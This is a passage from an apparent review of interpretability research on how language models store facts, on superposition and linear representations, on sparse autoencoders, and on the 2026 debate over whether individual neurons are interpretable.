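The grammar experiment is a good reason not to treat a high score as a sign of factual knowledge. The failed edits are harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits work in only one direction, and a one-way link from Canada to Ottawa is still stored information, whether or not it counts as knowledge. The weak effect of a few neurons is also to be expected if hundreds contribute to each answer.

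Niu and colleagues agree with the 2023 criticism of tracing but disagree with its suggestion that understanding a model better may not help people change it. They think researchers had focused too narrowly on MLP layers and needed to study the whole process of recall.

### Looking up attributes and extracting the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had already traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts. They describe three stages by which a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer, "Apple".

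First, early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the stream at the subject's last token, before the prompt indicates which attribute it asks for. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the stream at that position and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

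Next, the last position receives information about the relation, "is owned by". Blocking that position from attending to words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in later layers.

Finally, attention heads extract the answer from the subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the stream at the subject, so the heads did more than copy the strongest attribute. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights also linked the subject to the answer, which suggests that attention heads store some facts too. Figures based on top tokens are approximate, because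 the unembedding is designed for the final layer and may decode earlier layers inaccurately.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, agree about the first stage but found that extraction is less selective. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Several components each made a partial contribution, and only the sum reliably favoured the right answer. With invented numbers, the logits might add up like this:

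| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers at the last token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |

Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, whether or not they answer the question. For instance, one head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt was about his country. Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, mostly regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last token promote countries in general.

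Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts, and early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. But if the account is right, the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy need not have a single location, even within one forward pass. The account may also help explain the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", since training strengthens a lookup from A to B but the reverse would need a separate lookup at B.

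### Tests on newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the GPT and LLaMA families, early MLP layers had large effects at the subject's last token, as the earlier work predicts. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects.

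A second test did not support a special role for attention. Choe and colleagues restored the clean state but held the layers with the most concentrated effects at their corrupted values. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed:

| Model | Attention layers held | MLP layers held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
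| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

The researchers suspect that information bypassed the blocked attention layers. They put more trust in a third test, which zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers. In the Qwen models, zeroing early attention layers clearly reduced the number of relevant words the model produced. The researchers conclude that these models store many of their facts in attention layers.

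This conclusion goes further than the evidence. To recognise the Space Needle, a model must combine "Space" and "Needle", and only attention can do that. Zeroing early attention would therefore disrupt recall even if every fact were stored in the MLP layers. The difference between families isn't consistent either, since LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the third test.

Causal tracing remains a common way to choose which layers to edit. In *Moir* (2026), a study of editing methods, causal tracing pointed to layers 2–8 of Llama-3.1-8B, but the paper cautions that the MLP weights there "do not store facts in isolation". Barez and colleagues similarly regard localisation as a useful starting point that can't explain a mechanism by itself, partly because a network may hold the same information in several places.

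The traced location can also depend on how a prompt presents the information. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3. The effect peaked in earlier layers for formulas and verbal descriptions, and in middle layers for specific instances of the same rules. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20, and tracing two wordings about the Space Needle pointed to layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, but the model's weights were the same for every wording. Either the model stores the fact in several layers and the wording determines which matter most, or the trace reflects how the model processes the prompt more than where it stores the fact.

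## Are concepts stored as directions, and do they outnumber the dimensions?

There is good evidence that transformers represent many concepts as directions, though some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to take up a plane instead of a line. The evidence that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions is much less direct. Small artificial networks do this, and the mathematics allows it in large ones, but nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to count.

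The question matters because the residual stream at a subject's last token is a single vector that can contain many of the subject's attributes, and later components have to read one attribute without interference from the others.

### Two separate hypotheses

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature $i$ has its own direction $v_i$, and an activation $x$ is a sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is present:

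$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, v_i$$

The strength $f_i$ can be a complicated function of the text. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

According to the superposition hypothesis, there are also more features, $m$, than dimensions, $d$. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $d$. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that a network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

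A network that stored 200 features along 200 separate directions in a 512-dimensional stream would satisfy the first hypothesis but not the second.

### Squeezing five features into two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition can occur at all by training a tiny network to compress a list of features and then restore it. Each feature strength $f_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

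$$x = Wf \qquad\qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions $v_i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, the result depends on sparsity:

| Sparsity | What the network stores |
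|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% | All five features, pointing to the corners of a pentagon |

The opposite pairs are easy to check by hand. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0, the activation is 0.8 and the read-outs are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns the second into 0, so both are right. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, the activation is 0.3, and the network wrongly outputs 0.3 and 0. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always guess the average for the other. If each feature is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, the expected losses are

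$$L_{\text{share}} = \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

When both features are always present, sharing a dimension gives an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.08 for dropping one feature. When each is present 10% of the time, the error is 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping one. Without the ReLU, the −0.8 would count as an error. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

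Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. Although all the features were equally important, some had almost no direction in narrow networks. As the width grew, more features gained directions, until every feature had one. The width needed for this grew roughly as $k \log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the total number of features and $k$ is the average number active at a time. Networks both narrower and wider than this stored more features than they had dimensions, so a network can use superposition and still leave some concepts out.

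These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but the researchers chose the features and how sparse they were. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### How many features could a layer read?

In a real network, later layers have to read the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that storing features linearly does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover them. A probe with vector $b_i$ gives

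$$b_i \cdot x = f_i\,(b_i \cdot v_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} f_j\,(b_i \cdot v_j)$$

and the sum on the right is interference. In the worst case, all the active features push the reading in the same direction. To keep the total error below $\epsilon$ with $k$ active features, it is enough for each overlap to stay below about $\epsilon/k$. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the dimensions needed grow roughly with $k^2$. Ignoring constants, the requirements are:

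| How the features are read | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| By any algorithm, for every combination of $k$ features | $k \log(m/k)$ is enough |
| By linear probes, for every combination | At least $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$; $k^2 \log m$ is enough |
| By linear probes, with high probability for a given combination | $k \log m$ is enough |

The first row is a classical result, and Garg and colleagues proved the second. They also showed that adding a bias and an activation function to the probes hardly helps.

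Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derived the third row. If the directions are random, interference from different features partly cancels. Without other noise, linear probes have a chance of at most $\delta$ of making any error larger than $\epsilon$ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

About 3,060 dimensions are enough to represent a million features when 20 are active at once, given an error limit of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%. When 100 are active, about 15,300 are enough. Real features are not arranged at random, and some, like "Christmas" and "December", tend to occur together. The calculation therefore shows that large-scale superposition is feasible, but not that language models use it.

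### Reading a board from a list of moves

Testing linear representation is easier in a board game, because the moves determine the state of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. Players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they enclose. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, and its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

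Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27–29% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, so the researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies they report across layers:

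| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe can recover its colour only by combining the "mine" or "yours" label with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it has no hidden layer. The original linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour instead of "mine" or "yours". This explanation removed an apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, but it also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute. When a linear probe fails, there may always be better labels that nobody has tried.

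Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. They added a direction to the residual stream to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. However, this representation does not fully explain the network's predictions, because late in the game the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board.

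The finding has held up well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same linear representation in separately trained networks, including one with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) measured how much of the board can be guessed from who placed each disc, without working out any flips. Guessing this way was 80% accurate when squares were labelled black, white or empty, which is better than the original linear probe's 74%. With the labels mine, yours and empty, guessing was 81% accurate but the linear probe reached 99%, so the network must have worked out most of the flips.

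Garg applied the same test to language models. Linear probes trained to tell true from false statements about which number is larger were also 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. A classifier given only the wording got 49%, about chance, so the probes had detected something more general than wording. But probes predicted the coordinates of places in New York City no better than a classifier given only the names.

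Even in Othello, the individual directions may not fully describe how the model represents the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced the 192 separate directions (three for each square) with vectors for squares, vectors for disc states and a rule for combining them. This version was also 99% accurate, used 57.5% as many parameters, and could reproduce the original directions almost exactly. All three researchers had worked on the earlier Othello studies, so this is not an independent assessment.

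Othello says little about superposition, because Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions and the board needs at most 192 directions.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A location can be split into two features if latitude and longitude are independent, but a point on a circle can't be, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

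They found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order. A circle is a natural format for a calendar, because Sunday is next to Monday and counting forward by two days is a rotation:

$$\text{day } n \;\rightarrow\; \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use these circles to answer questions about dates. Engels and colleagues therefore propose that activations are sums of many low-dimensional features, some of them planes. This contradicts the idea that every concept is a single direction. It is still consistent with much of the linear account, because each circle lies in a plane that the model adds to the other features.

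The more recent *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) questions what the circles do. It confirms that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle, but finds that the model computes "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers. The model also uses the same neurons for weekdays and hours.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, whether points between two days on the circle have any meaning. When they moved an early activation around the circle at a steady speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The change was smoother when they intervened close to the output. If the circle represented continuous time, late Monday should be close to Tuesday. But mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and mentioning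 "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day hardly affected which hour the model predicted.

If the days are seven separate states, they might be seven ordinary features arranged in a circle. They would then be a weaker counterexample than they first seemed, although we would still need to explain the arrangement.

### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

Neither hypothesis identifies the directions. With a probe, researchers have to choose a concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used:

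$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder calculates the strength of each of $F$ features, and the decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\lVert w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}\rVert\right]$$

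The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. The second term includes the length of $w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the terms. Training the SAE does not change the language model.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Strengthening features changed the model's output in ways that matched the features' descriptions. However,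 about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers warn that their list of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features match the model's own computations.

### Does the dictionary list the model's own features?

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The problem appeared in three language models and was worse for TopK SAEs, a popular design that keeps only the strongest features for each input. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide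 up the activations, not a definitive list of features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappeared in different runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while each of the others had little effect on its own. In artificial data, different runs also found the same low-dimensional spaces but divided them into different directions. We would expect this if some features are planes, because a plane has no single correct pair of axes.

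In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as high as those from trained transformers on an automated test of interpretability, in which a language model describes each feature and predicts where it will activate. A likely reason is that random layers preserve some of the structure already in the text. By itself, an interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence of learning, as is an accurate probe.

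These results cast doubt on the claim that SAEs recover a model's true features, but the model may still have such features, and its concepts may still be directions.

### Are SAEs better than simpler tools?

Three other tests from 2025 compared SAEs with methods that need less compute. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Engels and Nanda, trained probes on SAE features and on ordinary activations for 113 classification datasets. They chose difficult conditions where SAEs might help, such as few examples or incorrect labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

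AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on two tasks:

| Method | Detecting a concept (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering the output (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between two average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Part of the problem was picking the right feature. When the researchers chose it using labelled examples instead of its description, the detection score rose to about 0.92.

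Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training data. Linear probes did this almost perfectly, while probes on SAE features did clearly worse. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. In March 2025, the team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority, though it did not consider SAEs useless.

All three tests count against SAEs as a tool, but not against linear representation. If anything, they support it, because linear probes and differences between averages also treat a concept as a direction.

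Peng, Kleinberg, Nikhil Garg and others replied in 2025 that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. This is a fair point about the comparisons, which all started with a concept researchers had chosen in advance. But differences between random seeds matter more for discovery, because a second run may find different concepts. Vompa suggests that some of the failures arise because standard SAEs read each feature in a single, nearly linear step, which may miss features that a model packs too densely for linear reading. A better decoder might recover them.

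SAEs also provide some indirect evidence for superposition in real models. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated that two networks with identical features can look very different if they pack those features along unrelated directions. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, a standard similarity score would be only about 0.1. The features themselves should match much better, and in pretrained vision and language models, SAE features did match better than raw activations. Liu and colleagues call this "consistent with superposition", and the evidence supports little more than that. One objection raised in 2026 is that superposition was a misreading in the first place.

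## Can individual neurons be understood after all?

Many neurons in current language models seem to have one main function that a person can describe, at least when they fire strongly. The estimate that this holds for about 90% of cases is preliminary and comes from a single company. Predicting one token may also require hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is easy to understand.

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread that evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped build the case against neurons while at OpenAI.

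### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network from 2014 on which the field did much of its early work. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer.

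Superposition was a possible explanation, because a network with more concepts than neurons might use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and others described a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to do this, spreading a car feature across several neurons that otherwise responded to dogs.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. As Cammarata recounts, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023 on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's loosest measure. Much of the field moved on to sparse autoencoders.

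Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates the observation from this particular explanation of it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, $A$ and $B$, with activations

$$h_1 = f_A + f_B \qquad\qquad h_2 = f_A - f_B$$

Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But there are only as many features as neurons, and the feature directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons.

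### A second look at the image network

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press article on the essay, reports that foxes' pointed faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats all activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation. According to the article, researchers originally studied such neurons by generating images that activated them as strongly as possible. Because the training set contained so many cats and dogs, this method tended to add whiskers and fur, which made a shape detector look like an animal detector.

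The "dog" neurons in the 2020 circuit have a similar explanation. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team found that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars as well as dogs. Cammarata also says that no later neuron uses the supposed hidden car signal, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

He blames the messy last layer on the network's architecture. When he made some standard improvements to the design and kept the size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

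Cammarata also tried to force superposition by shrinking one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were still interpretable, but each covered more. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. This is a good experiment, but shrinking a layer that handles thousands of rare concepts would be a harder test of his view. Curves appear in most photographs, and the toy model of superposition predicts that features share neurons only when they are usually absent.

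### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect more related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think this combination was arbitrary.

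His main figure for language models concerns neuron poles, which exist because of a change in how neurons work. In the original transformer, a neuron's activation was never negative. Many current models multiply two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$a_u = \mathrm{SiLU}\left(x \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{gate}}\right)\left(x \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{up}}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

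The first factor acts as a gate. If the two readings are 2 and −3, the gate is open and the activation is about −5.3. If they are −4 and −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is about 0.2. A strongly negative activation adds the reverse of the neuron's output vector to the stream, so each sign of the activation, or pole, can serve a different function.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. These estimates come from preliminary audits, and he reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

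He calls all of this a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact figure, which he included because early readers wanted a number. The figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, which is partly a matter of definition. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method that splits a neuron's activating texts into clusters and explains each separately. In one of its examples, the method separates causation from the use of prepositions, which could be counted as one job or two.

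Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the result look better. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, would count as two successes. If the poles were independent, a 90% rate would mean that about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and some of those would still have two jobs in total.

The growth story is also hard to refute from examples alone, because with enough steps one could connect almost any two things. Leiphone describes a neuron that might start with rapeseed flowers and spread to broccoli through the flowers' colour and shape and the dogs that run through flower fields.

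### Three objections

The essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, cites three critics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as difficult as before. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

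Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) presented Nanda as disputing the essay, which goes further than his remark.

Potts's objection was fair in October, when Goodfire had not yet published its technical results on language models. Hilton's objection is compatible with much of what Cammarata claims, because labelling a neuron is only a small part of explaining what a network does with it. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

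The dispute is also narrower than the essay's title suggests, because finding that each neuron stands for a single concept would be evidence against superposition among neurons, but not against superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If every neuron stood for a different concept, the stream would still have to carry far more concepts than it has dimensions.

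### Goodfire's tests on one language model

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP layers called experts. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so this is not an outside assessment.

The first experiment measured how many neurons matter at a time. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The selection changes from token to token, so this doesn't mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

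Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons make a given neuron fire and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A good description should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict its behaviour, so they gave the descriptions to another model and ran three tests:

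- **Detection.** The model judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers ablated the neuron and used these predictions in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover.
- **Synthesis.** From the description, the model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

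Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and that the best possible substitute would undo 0.008 of this. A simulation score of 73% then means that the simulated activations undid about 0.006. The simulation test is the most demanding of the three, because the description has to capture when and how strongly the neuron fires, closely enough for later layers to use the result. But the test covers only strong activations. The researchers found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

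Detection is easier than it sounds, because even an imprecise description can be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. Telling it from a passage about Utah would be a more informative test. Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor guide to how well the judge detects rare events. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, about 98% of the passages the judge picks out will be false alarms.

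### What outside groups found

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, released some of the best evidence for neurons in November 2025, before the essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. SAE features did no better than the neurons.

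Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP layer's output after it had been mapped into the residual stream, where individual dimensions have no fixed meaning. Measuring activations at the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Anthropic researchers had studied with learned features in another model. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. However, the researchers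 chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they say that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looks at what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). Judged only by what makes it fire, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

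They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This seems to support Cammarata, but he counts the functions of a pole, while they count individual firings.

They also support the earlier finding that facts have no single location. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

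*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as practical tools that need no training or labels. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

The main challenge to Goodfire's sparsity result came from a group posting on the forum LessWrong. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, the group found how many neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the same as in Goodfire's test. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

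| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when the count includes the shared expert, an MLP layer that processes every token and that Goodfire left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% when all the neurons are ranked together.

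Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two such models, the neurons responded to unusually few kinds of token, but much of this selectivity came from the router, which decides which tokens each expert receives. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet checked Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

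Transluce's 200 neurons and the 286,000 in Gemma 3 don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests. Transluce's count is for one choice between two verb forms, with everything else held at its average. The Gemma 3 count is for predicting whatever comes next, with everything else set to zero. It may also be too high, since a strongly activated neuron doesn't necessarily affect the prediction much, and choosing neurons by their effect might leave fewer. Neither count measures how many functions each neuron has.

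### Experiments that could separate the two views

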